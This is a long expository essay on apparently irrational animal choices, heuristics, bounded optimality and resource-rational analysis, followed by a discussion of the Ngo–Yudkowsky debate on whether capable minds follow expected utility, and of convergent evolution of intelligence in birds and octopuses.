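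Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, asked whether such shifts depend on nerve cells. Since a brainless cell shows them too, they suggest that organisms in general value options by comparing them with the available alternatives. There are exceptions. Individual ants change their preferences when a poorer option appears, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants do not in some situations when choosing a new home.

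The biologist Thomas Waite tested transitivity on twelve wild grey jays in Ontario. The birds collected raisins from wire tubes, and going further into a tube presumably felt more dangerous. Each jay made 50 visits for each pair of options. The averages were:

| Options | Visits on which jays took the nearer food |
|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm, or 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% |
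| 1 raisin at 28 cm, or 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% |

All twelve birds took the nearer food more than half the time in the first two choices, so transitivity requires them to prefer one raisin at 28 cm to three at 56 cm, but none showed a statistically significant preference for the one raisin. Waite pointed out that a simple rule could produce this pattern. If a jay is more likely to take a risk when the difference in raisins is bigger, it might accept the danger for two extra raisins but not for one.

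As a group, the jays were roughly indifferent in the last choice, so their preferences didn't form a complete cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a complete cycle in nematode worms. At certain doses, the worms preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

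Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, gave 16 wild hummingbirds a plate of artificial flowers. One type held 15 microlitres of 40 percent sugar solution and another held 45 microlitres of 30 percent solution. In a separate treatment they added a decoy with 10 microlitres of 35 percent solution, which is worse than the small, sweet flower in both respects. In human experiments, a decoy like this often makes people favour the option that clearly beats it. (The human effect isn't fully reliable. *The Limits of Attraction* reports several studies, with between 68 and 681 participants each, that found no sign of it.)

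The hummingbirds shifted the other way. With two types of flower, they made 59 percent of their visits to the large flowers and 41 percent to the small, sweet ones. With the decoy present, these figures fell to 54 and 28 percent. The large flowers' share of visits to the original two types therefore rose from 59 to 66 percent. Six birds visited the large flowers more often than before, even though some of their visits now went to the decoy. Still, the birds ranked the flowers in the same order in both treatments, and that order matched the energy the flowers supplied per second. Bateson and colleagues called the choices irrational only in a limited sense and didn't suggest that they harmed the birds.

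### Hungry birds

Somebody who prefers soup to cake before dinner and cake to soup afterwards isn't inconsistent, because they have eaten in between. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) suspected that changes in hunger also explained apparently irrational choices in animal experiments. Animals can't be told about the options as people can, so they have to learn about them by eating them, and training with a different set of foods may leave an animal more or less hungry at the test.

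They tested this on starlings that chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. There were two possible decoys, one of which supplied more food over time than the other. The experiment had three parts:

- Without any decoy, the researchers gave the birds extra food to imitate what each decoy would have supplied. The birds preferred the larger, later meal more strongly when they had eaten less.
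- Six birds trained with the decoys themselves, and ate whatever the decoys supplied. Their preferences shifted in the same direction, and some of their choices violated independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Another six birds trained with the decoys but received extra food to make up the difference. The violations disappeared.

A hungry bird benefits more from food, so it loses more by choosing the poorer option. The first result is good evidence that hunger alone can shift choices in this way. The last result is weaker evidence, because a small effect might not show up in only six birds.

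Schuck-Paim and colleagues then reinterpreted the hummingbird experiment. Bateson and colleagues had estimated that the decoy supplied 59.5 joules per second, compared with 81.9 for the small flower and 92.0 for the large one. Birds that spent some of their visits on decoys would have taken in energy more slowly, and hungrier birds have more reason to choose the richest flower. This explains why preference shifted towards the large flower, a direction that the usual account of decoys gets wrong.

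Hunger doesn't explain every case, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues did not claim that it does. *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014) reports an experiment that offered hummingbirds two options and then added one of two poorer ones. Each bird shifted towards the same original option whichever poorer one was added, but different birds shifted towards different options. Neither maximising energy nor the human decoy effect readily accounts for that. When Waite and colleagues gave grey jays extra food to hoard, the birds tended to accept more danger for a bigger reward, although the theory predicts that better-supplied animals should become more cautious.

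### Food that may soon be gone

Even an animal whose state stays constant can do best by choosing in a circle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a bird has two minutes to eat before it must fly on. A moth is worth 5 units of food and takes one minute to eat, but it will be gone by the second minute. Seeds are worth 4 units per minute of eating and will stay where they are. A snail is worth 7 units and takes both minutes to eat. No other food will turn up.

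| Available | Best plan | Food gained | Best result after the other first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth and seeds | Moth, then seeds | 9 | 8 |
| Seeds and snail | Seeds for both minutes | 8 | 7 |
| Moth and snail | Snail | 7 | 5 |

The best bird takes the moth over the seeds, the seeds over the snail, and the snail over the moth. If it always took the highest-ranked food available from a fixed ranking, it would get less food than it could in at least one of these situations. The best bird also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It takes the snail when only the moth and the snail are available, but when there are also seeds, it starts with the moth because it can use the second minute for the seeds.

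McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) prove the general point in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, using a model in which foods appear and disappear at random and the animal maximises its long-run rate of feeding. According to the University of Bristol, the result holds only if the options available now indicate what will be available soon and at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others. In the example, finding seeds now indicates that seeds will be available later, whereas finding a moth is not a good sign for the next minute. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found a related effect in which the mere presence of an option insures the animal against a run of bad luck.

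In *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014), the economist Herbert Gintis says the results are neither anomalous nor surprising, because there are really more than three options. He is right, because "moth, then seeds" is a different outcome from "moth, then nothing". The bird's preferences among complete two-minute meals are consistent, since it prefers 9 units to 8, 8 to 7 and 7 to 5. Its choices break the axioms only when they are treated as choices among single foods, so a biologist who records only the first thing the bird eats will wrongly conclude that its preferences are inconsistent.

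The model shows that circular choices can be optimal, but not that any real animal's choices are. Waite refilled the tubes as soon as each jay flew off, so the food was not about to disappear. The model therefore applies to the jays only if they brought expectations from the forest into the experiment, which isn't far-fetched. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may work equally well where they evolved but very differently in a laboratory. Latty suggested to Nature News that animals may have evolved to decide whether to eat one item or keep looking, and that offering them all the options at once is unusual.

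Circular choices may also come from a way of deciding that reduces errors caused by noise in the brain. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues studied people in three experiments and modelled a chooser whose internal signals are noisy. The chooser gives less weight to whichever option is behind at each moment of a comparison. This exaggerates the difference between the options, so later noise is less likely to reverse the decision. The weight given to an option's features then depends on the alternative, which can make choices circular. Unlike the bird with the moth, this chooser makes errors that a noiseless mind would avoid, but in the model a consistent chooser with the same noise would make more.

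### An equal share of everything

Slime moulds also come close to the best possible result with very little calculation. Researchers placed them between two areas with different amounts of food and compared their movements with ten possible rules. The most elaborate rule, the Gittins index, is the only one of the ten that is provably optimal for this kind of problem. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that the slime moulds' behaviour best fitted a rule of middling complexity, which explores each area in proportion to the rewards already found there. This rule is far simpler to compute than the Gittins index and does nearly as well.

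Some human rules of thumb match or beat methods designed to optimise. An investor dividing money among N assets can put 1/N into each. Under the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, the investor instead estimates each asset's average return and how the assets rise and fall together, then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. Markowitz later said that he had split the money in his own retirement account evenly between shares and bonds.

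DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of financial data. They fitted the models to past returns and scored each on the returns that followed. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, the portfolio's value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. They also calculated that, with figures typical of the American stock market, the basic optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data for 25 assets, or 6,000 for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal division, whereas investors commonly use 60 or 120 months.

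Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied in *In Defense of Optimization* that the optimised portfolios had done badly because returns were estimated from such short periods. When they used longer records, or even crude but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. So the original result shows that optimising with poor estimates can be worse than not estimating at all, but it doesn't show that optimising is useless.

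### Bias and variance

Suppose two shares have unknown true average returns of 7 and 9 percent a year, and in a typical year each share's return differs from its true average by 20 percentage points. Over ten years, a share's observed average return will typically be about 6.3 points away from its true average. If the shares move independently, there is a 41 percent chance that the share with the lower true average will have the higher observed average over those ten years.

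An investor who ignores the record and assumes that both shares return 8 percent is off by one point each time. Statisticians call an error of this kind bias, meaning how far a method is from the truth on average over all the data it might have received. Variance is how much its estimates scatter from one set of data to another. The average squared error of an estimate is

error = bias² + variance.

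The fixed guess has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. The average of the record has no bias, but after ten years its variance is 400/10 = 40. The average becomes more accurate than the fixed guess only after 400 years. Using either to forecast next year's return adds an error from that year's ups and downs, which no method can remove.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-author Henry Brighton use this trade-off in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) to explain why ignoring information can help. They argue that when a mind has only a small sample of an uncertain world, some bias is acceptable if it greatly reduces variance. One of their main examples is the take-the-best rule. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person considers clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. The person stops at the first clue that favours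 one city and ignores the rest.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 problems of this sort. Regression was right more often on the cases it had learned from (77 percent against 75), but take-the-best was right more often on new cases (71 percent against 68). Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while regression used 7.7.

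Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the structure of its environment. For take-the-best, one can check this from the proper weights of the clues. If three clues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weaker clues can never outweigh a stronger one, so take-the-best gives the same answers as the full weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker clues together can outweigh the strongest, so take-the-best will sometimes go wrong even with perfect knowledge of the weights.

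### Heuristics as extreme priors

None of this need embarrass Bayes' rule. An investor who thinks true returns are usually about a point away from 8 percent should neither ignore the record nor trust it completely. Bayes' rule says to start at 8 and move part of the way towards the record, by a fraction that grows as the record lengthens. These are the average squared errors for the two shares:

| Years of data | Ignore the record | Trust the record | Best blend | Weight on the record in the blend |
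|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

Blending the record with a prior estimate always does better than ignoring the record or trusting it completely. Under Bayes' rule, someone who was already certain that the return was 8 percent would ignore the record. Trusting it completely is the limiting case for someone who thought every return equally plausible. Equal division similarly suits an investor who is certain that the assets are indistinguishable.

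Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, proved the same kind of result for take-the-best and for tallying, which counts the clues on each side without weighting them. Each is the limit of a family of Bayesian methods as the prior becomes infinitely strong, with ordinary regression at the other end. In their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength always performed best. They concluded that throwing information away is never optimal if computational effort doesn't matter. On this account, heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world, not because they are simple.

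This is a convincing defence of the standard claim. Take-the-best beat regression, but it didn't beat the best use of the same information. The defence is less helpful as advice, because the blend in the table requires the investor to know how widely true returns are spread. Suppose an investor with ten years of data believes that true returns typically lie three percentage points from 8 percent, and so gives the record a weight of 20 percent. The average squared error is then 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 40 = 2.24, more than twice the error from ignoring the record. Knowing the true spread would have reduced that smaller error by only 0.02. Some of the 14 models that failed to beat equal division were Bayesian, so a method can follow Bayes' rule and still have a prior that doesn't suit the market.

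As with the thermometer, a Bayesian description of the rule doesn't show that anyone using it holds the matching prior.

### The best program for a given machine

Even if a blend is always at least as good, a mind might still use the cruder rule because the blend takes too much work. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) builds this limit into the definition of rationality. The usual ideal is an agent that takes the best action in each situation, however long that action takes to find. The paper instead calls a program bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would achieve a higher average score in the same environments.

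The definition has two advantages. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so once someone has specified the environments and the scoring, a best one must exist, even if nobody can find it. The definition also avoids an infinite regress. An agent that tried to work out how long to think would have to decide how long to think about that, and so on, but a bounded-optimal program doesn't have to, because its designer or natural selection has already settled how much thinking it does.

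Exact bounded optimality is very hard to prove, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if it matches the best program on all sufficiently hard problems when given a machine faster by some fixed factor. An agent can meet it even when it must act at an unknown deadline and its method of solving a problem gives better answers if it knows from the start how long it has. The agent can run the method with a time limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, always keeping the latest completed answer. When the deadline comes, the last completed run will have had at least about a quarter of the total time, so on a machine four times as fast, the agent would do as well as one that had known the deadline all along.

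Bounded optimality constrains a mind's design more than the Carnot-style limit does, because the score depends on the program as well as its answers. But the best program depends on the machine and environment. A slime mould and a laptop can both be bounded-optimal and have no internal structure in common, so bounded optimality gives little support to the claim that every successful mind needs some particular structure.

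The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turned the idea into a method for psychology in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. A researcher states the problem a mental process solves, lists the operations the mind could use and the time and computation each requires, works out the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

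Their work on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a first guess, illustrates this. Suppose a traveller estimates the length of a journey by starting from the time a similar trip took, which is 32 minutes too long, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. If the traveller loses 1 point for each minute of error and 3 for each round of thought, the total loss after 2, 3 or 4 rounds is 14, 13 or 14 points. The best plan is to stop after three rounds, with the estimate still 4 minutes too high, because removing the remaining bias isn't worth the effort.

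### Can any behaviour be made optimal?

Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function seems to apply here too. If the traveller stops after two rounds instead of three, a researcher can say that the traveller must lose 6 points for each round of thinking, which makes stopping at two optimal again. For any number of rounds, some penalty makes stopping there optimal. Similarly, a biologist can explain an animal's odd choice as optimal if free to assume whatever level of hunger or ancestral environment would make it so.

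The charge is fair when the costs are inferred from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. But the traveller's model also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the cost of thinking. Each round of thinking removes half as much error as the one before, so doubling the penalty for error should make the traveller think for exactly one more round. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the direction of such effects in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*. Their two experiments varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, which a fixed habit of stopping early would not explain.

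That is good evidence that people respond to these costs, but a rule much cruder than the optimal one could respond in the same direction. To show that people are close to optimal, researchers must also correctly predict how much people adjust, using costs measured in a different task.

The starling experiment passes this kind of test better than most. Schuck-Paim and colleagues manipulated hunger directly and predicted which way preferences would shift, and that the shift would disappear when all the birds had eaten equally. The model of disappearing food could be tested too. Latty proposed training animals on foods that vanish and reappear with different probabilities. If the moth in the example stayed for both minutes, it would be worth 10 units in total, and a bird that had learned this should switch from the snail to the moth. If the bird still took the snail after long training, that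 would count against the idea that it adjusts to future options. A defender could still say that the bird's rule evolved somewhere else, but would then need to measure how long food lasts there.

Researchers often claim that an animal's bias is adaptive without measuring its effect on fitness. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* argues that natural selection doesn't work by principles of coherence and that apparently irrational choices can be adaptive. The first point is sound, but the paper leaves the extent to which such biases affect the monkeys' fitness to future studies. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) questions whether behaviour that achieves an individual's goal is irrational merely because it is inconsistent. That is reasonable only where somebody has checked that the behaviour achieves the goal.

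Recent experiments have moved closer to natural conditions. *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2026) provides the first evidence that phantom decoys, options an animal can detect but not obtain, change the choices of free-ranging wild animals. In *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, mice changed how they foraged in response to food they couldn't reach, and the researchers suggest that they were reacting to a missed opportunity. Good food that is out of reach now may be within reach soon, so the reaction could be useful in the way McNamara and colleagues describe. The shift in behaviour is well supported, but it doesn't show whether the mice end up better fed.

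*No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (2026) found that adding empty flowers to a cluster did not attract bumblebees to it. Many plants keep flowers that have changed colour and no longer hold nectar, and the researchers thought these might make the full flowers beside them seem better by contrast. They gave individual bees a choice between two equally rewarding clusters of artificial flowers, one of which also had empty flowers of another colour.

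## Human intelligence as evidence about other minds

Natural selection shaped the human brain, as it did the foraging rules of jays and bumblebees. For most of human history, it favoured brains that helped people find food, avoid predators, get on with neighbours and raise children. Understanding orbits did not help early humans leave more descendants, yet people with much the same brains landed on the Moon in 1969. Something in those brains worked far outside the conditions in which they evolved, and other capable minds may or may not need the same thing.

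### A small pattern in a large brain

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing whether very capable AI systems would be consequentialists, meaning they would choose actions for their expected results. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was applying a powerful idea too broadly. Ngo said that evolution adapted humans to pursue results in one environment, and that they can do so in a new one only if it closely resembles the old one or if they can reflect on their own aims. Yudkowsky replied that a weak resemblance is enough when the pattern behind the behaviour is simple, and that the "human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple."

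The pattern he had in mind is a loose form of expected utility. People want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and prefer actions that are likely to lead to what they want most. This pattern isn't specific to life on the savanna. A hunter deciding whether to track a wounded antelope for another day must weigh how much the meat matters against the chance of getting it. An engineer deciding whether to add a backup valve to a rocket faces the same kind of choice. If selection builds a brain with this pattern, the pattern will also work on rockets, provided the brain can learn how rockets behave.

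Ngo pointed out that people often follow a rule, such as not killing, without seeing it as a means to anything. Yudkowsky answered that this shows only how badly people perceive the structure of their own thinking. This answer makes his claim harder to test, because if an observer can count following a rule as pursuing a result even when the person has no result in mind, almost any behaviour could qualify, as in Shah's example of the twitching creature.

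### Asking for a prediction

Ngo asked whether expected utility theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures that evolved to run around the savanna had also gone to the Moon. Ngo wanted successful predictions instead, arguing that a deep theory tends to yield insights in unexpected places, so people should have learned something new from expected utility if it is as fundamental as Yudkowsky believes.

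Yudkowsky thought it does make predictions, but ones too familiar to impress anyone. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by how they helped ancestors reproduce, and so predicts that people will enjoy sex. Organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead, and Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts that they don't, even if a sceptic will call the prediction about sex common sense. Ngo agreed that evolutionary psychology explains some obvious facts. But many people have misapplied it, and Ngo thought it very hard to tell who has without asking for predictions in advance.

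Ngo and Yudkowsky had a similar exchange about probability theory. When Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction the theory had made, Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell-shaped curve. For example, the total of 100 dice will fall between 317 and 383 about 95 percent of the time. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility, including the rules for optimal stopping, as a prediction of expected utility theory, but he thought this would be too easy and would have little to do with what goes on inside an AI.

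Suppose a house-hunter sees 100 flats in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and can only compare it with those already seen. The best policy for getting the very best flat is to reject the first 37 and then take the next one that beats them all. It succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and no policy does better. That limit applies to every house-hunter, but it doesn't show that any house-hunter's brain contains the rule.

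Yudkowsky did offer one prediction about the inside of a mind. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events, then use roughly the product of these weights to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. This prediction is more useful than the one about sex because it could fail. But Ngo pointed out that it had not yet succeeded, and researchers have only since begun to test it on language models.

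Ngo had opened the conversation with a different objection, that abstractions fit less well when applied to a messy world. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky had written a great deal about this, but AI then became far more capable simply because people trained networks with much more computing power. Yudkowsky answered that his argument was about what happens once AI is already very capable, and that something else had happened first. Similarly, a start-up that can't hire programmers never finds out whether its app could have handled a million users, but its theory of how to handle them may still be correct. Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect when someone assumes that nothing else will matter more. Yudkowsky accepted this, and his concession also applies to expected utility,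 which could be a simple and real pattern without being the main thing that determines how a given mind behaves.

Ngo also warned that people easily overrate a theory that fits the known data elegantly, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he already allowed for this by being less confident than he would be about thermodynamics. He argued that someone lost in a forest should still work out which way is probably north, though with less confidence than someone holding a map. He said that there are only two main data points on general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to theorise about them will rely on unstated theories instead. Ngo thought that having so few data points made it worse that the theory had predicted nothing about either.

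Yudkowsky is right that old evidence counts, because under Bayes' rule it does not matter when someone learned it. But by the same rule, his examples are weak evidence. Almost every theory of the mind, including one on which the mind is a collection of special methods, makes it very probable that people want some things more than others. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the observation barely changes the odds between the theories.

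### Culture and the Moon

The Moon landing is more surprising, but it has a rival explanation. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argues that selection did little to make the ancestors of chimpanzees good at technology because they had no culture that accumulated from one generation to the next. Selection for applying general intelligence to technology is much stronger once such a culture exists. Ngo thinks culture stayed so limited before humans mainly because accumulation is very sensitive to how accurately each generation copies the last.

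The number of techniques a population knows can depend heavily on how well each generation learns from the last. Suppose each generation invents one technique and learns a fixed share of those the previous generation knew. If the share is 50 percent, the total levels off at 2 techniques. At 90 percent it levels off at 10, and at 99 percent at 100. Raising the share from 50 to 99 percent therefore multiplies the total by fifty, even though each generation still invents only one technique.

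People 50,000 years ago had brains much like those of the Apollo engineers, so culture must explain most of the difference between them. The Moon landing therefore doesn't show how far a single brain can generalise. But culture doesn't explain why a child can learn calculus, which no ancestor needed. Yudkowsky's simple pattern doesn't fully explain this either, because knowing what one wants and how likely each plan is to work doesn't supply the ability to learn new mathematics.

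### Simple principles or a Swiss army knife

Salamon and colleagues had already looked for evidence about the "intelligibility of intelligence", the extent to which efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, rather than being a collection of solutions to special cases. If intelligence is highly intelligible, evolution should be able to make a cleverer animal by adding more copies of existing brain structures. If it isn't, making a cleverer animal should be more like completing a telephone directory from its first half, where no simple edit will produce the missing numbers.

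Salamon and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject brain size as a measure of intelligence. They compare it to judging how engines work by their size, which may predict acceleration but reveals little about the design. Brain areas also don't all scale up equally. The first visual area of the human cortex is about twice as large as a macaque's, while the later visual areas, which also help with attention, working memory and number, are about seven times as large. Evolution may have built these areas by repeating one kind of circuit, as Salamon and colleagues' argument requires, but we can't tell from brain size alone.

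Their second piece of evidence is that complex learning evolved separately in several distantly related lineages, including octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. This suggests that it can evolve fairly easily from a simple starting point.

The third points partly the other way. Human brains are very good at seeing and navigating, which mattered to our ancestors, but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which didn't. Salamon and colleagues suggest that people handle new tasks by using old abilities, such as picturing an abstract relation as a shape. They infer that special abilities evolve more easily than general ones, but also that many sets of special abilities can approximate general intelligence. The evidence from human culture is also mixed, since communities have become more capable through both broad innovations, such as the scientific method, and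 narrow ones, such as potato farming.

Salamon and colleagues call the evidence extremely preliminary and conclude only that it "weakly" suggests that the design of intelligent machines may be relatively intelligible, which is about as strong a conclusion as it supports.

They contrast this view with that of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who compared human intelligence to a Swiss army knife with a separate tool for each kind of problem. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) states as a law that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence. Evolution instead bundled together many "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own area, such as faces, contagion or the movement of objects. Such a mind also needs ways to decide which program should be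 in charge. Tooby learned how hard this is when he was halfway up a cliff and his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep climbing to safety.

The law resembles the modest version of the no-free-lunch result, that every learner has a bias that will fail somewhere. But a learner can be bad at patterns that hardly ever occur and good at nearly all those that do, so the result doesn't imply a separate program for each subject. Salamon and colleagues make the related point that a generally useful intelligence can exist only if the tasks it learns share some regularity. Tooby also denied that intelligence would appear simply because computers became large enough. Since then, networks trained by a few general methods have learned to translate, write software and prove theorems, without anyone building a program for each. This is strong evidence against the law as a limit on how people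 can produce intelligence. It doesn't rule out specialised parts inside the trained network or the human brain.

Yudkowsky's view allows many such parts, since he says only that the coherence among them is simple. So the fact that humans have achieved spaceflight but are poor at mental arithmetic fits both accounts fairly well.

### Crows and chimpanzees

In biology, convergent evolution means that separate lineages evolve similar traits. This is different from the convergence claim about rational agency. Convergent evolution is useful evidence about minds because traits that keep evolving may be hard to do without. But a shared trait only counts as this kind of evidence if the lineages evolved it separately, instead of inheriting it from a common ancestor.

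The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like creature that lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of six layers, while the corresponding parts of a bird's brain look like clusters. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over whether these structures have a shared origin. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found similar circuits in the two groups and concluded that both had inherited them from their common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles found that the structures grow from different regions of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

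Two of three related studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined both the circuits and their development. One, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), followed the development of neurons in chickens, geckos and mice. The finished circuits were much alike, but they developed at different times, in different orders and in different parts of the brain. Another team found that birds and mammals make similar circuits from different types of cell. This is the best evidence so far that the circuits evolved separately.

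The separation was not complete, however, as birds and mammals share some of the components of these regions. The third study, which used deep learning to compare DNA, found that chickens, mice and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. The research groups also found that birds and mammals have kept similar inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* notes that many of the forebrain's cell populations have changed little across vertebrates, even where the anatomy looks very different.

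The comparison does show that some features are optional, including a large brain and layers throughout the cortex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. *Conscious birds* reports that birds have cortex-like layers and columns only in the areas that handle the senses.

Other features may be harder to replace. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that evolved separately in birds and mammals:

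- many neurons in the areas that combine information;
- a region comparable to the mammalian prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to the areas that combine information;
- patterns of neural activity that can support working memory.

These solutions are plausibly necessary for intelligence in vertebrates, but both lineages may have found them because they shared a starting point. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", and that outside them "it's a wild west".

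The four features also don't include a utility function. Grey jays belong to the crow family, and the jays in Waite's experiment chose among raisins in a way that a single ranking of the options doesn't explain, so a complex brain evidently doesn't guarantee consistent preferences.

### Octopuses

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish offer a more distant comparison, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 600 million years ago and was probably a worm-like creature with a simple nervous system. Scientific American's *Do octopus brains work like humans'* (2026) describes a doughnut-shaped brain around the oesophagus, with more than half of an octopus's neurons in its arms. Yet octopuses, like mammals, have a map of visual space in the brain and neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. Some of their brain areas also strengthen connections between neurons in a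 way that resembles how mammals are thought to form memories, but through different molecules.

*Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes the wiring of a part of the octopus brain that is important for learning. Signals spread out to a very large number of small cells and then converge on fewer output cells. The learning centres of insects and the mammalian cerebellum have the same plan, which helps a brain represent each input by the activity of only a few cells. But each of the octopus's 22 million simple cells receives just one input, unlike typical cells in the middle layer of such networks, so the similar wiring may do a somewhat different job.

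Octopuses and insects may not have evolved this plan independently. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* found that cells in the octopus's learning centre resemble those in the fly's, and notes that other researchers have suggested a common origin for such structures. If those researchers are right, the plan has fewer independent origins.

Similar abilities can nevertheless come from very different brains. *Time in mind* describes tests in which the same signal meant different things in different settings. To choose correctly later, a cuttlefish had to remember where and under what conditions it had learned about the signal. Cuttlefish can remember events this way although they lack a hippocampus, which vertebrates rely on for such memories.

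The pressures that produced large brains may differ too. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species, allowing for body size and ancestry. They found larger brains in species that live on or near the sea floor than in those of the open water, but no sign that sociable species have larger brains. These correlations can't show what caused large brains in octopuses. But octopuses mostly live alone, so complicated social lives are an unlikely explanation, whereas a popular theory holds that primates evolved large brains to cope with group life.

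Barton and Barrett warn against inferring similar thinking from similar behaviour. A severed octopus arm goes on exploring in complex ways, so it isn't obvious where the octopus's knowledge is. They apply the same caution to human babies, who in one well-known test keep reaching for a toy where they first found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Babies who fail can pass if an experimenter adds weights to their arms or stands them up. Barton and Barrett argue that this shouldn't happen if success depended only on a stable idea of the object stored in the brain. Watching an animal solve a problem is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has a world model, though their argument doesn't show that minds can do without one.

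### Two examples, one of which produced the other

Yudkowsky's two data points are not independent, because natural selection produced humans. Suppose that under one hypothesis all capable minds have a certain structure, and under a rival hypothesis half do. Finding the structure in two minds picked independently at random favours the first hypothesis by 4 to 1. If the first mind had copied its structure into the second, the finding would favour the first hypothesis by only 2 to 1.

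Natural selection has no foresight and doesn't compare plans, which is why the giraffe's laryngeal nerve takes such a long detour. So of the two known general optimisers, only human intelligence plans ahead. Together they provide a single observation, that a process without foresight produced a species that plans by favouring reproduction for long enough. Yudkowsky uses them this way when he says that if hard optimisation didn't produce minds that choose actions by their predicted outcomes, humans wouldn't think like that.

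The single example of humans is enough to show that selection for survival in one environment can produce abilities that reach far beyond it. It doesn't show that selection must do so, or that every mind with such abilities works as human minds do. Selection has acted on beetles and slime moulds over the same period without producing such abilities in them. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his claim covers only minds that solve many new kinds of problem. But crows and octopuses solve some new problems and haven't reached the Moon, so humans are still the only example of a species that has.

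Observer selection is also a problem. Salamon and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that nervous systems may evolve only through an unlikely coincidence that never happens on most planets with life. Whether thinking beings arise on one in ten such planets or one in a billion, a large enough universe will contain some, and all of them will find that intelligence arose on their own planet. Human existence is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, although some philosophers argue that it favours hypotheses with more observers.

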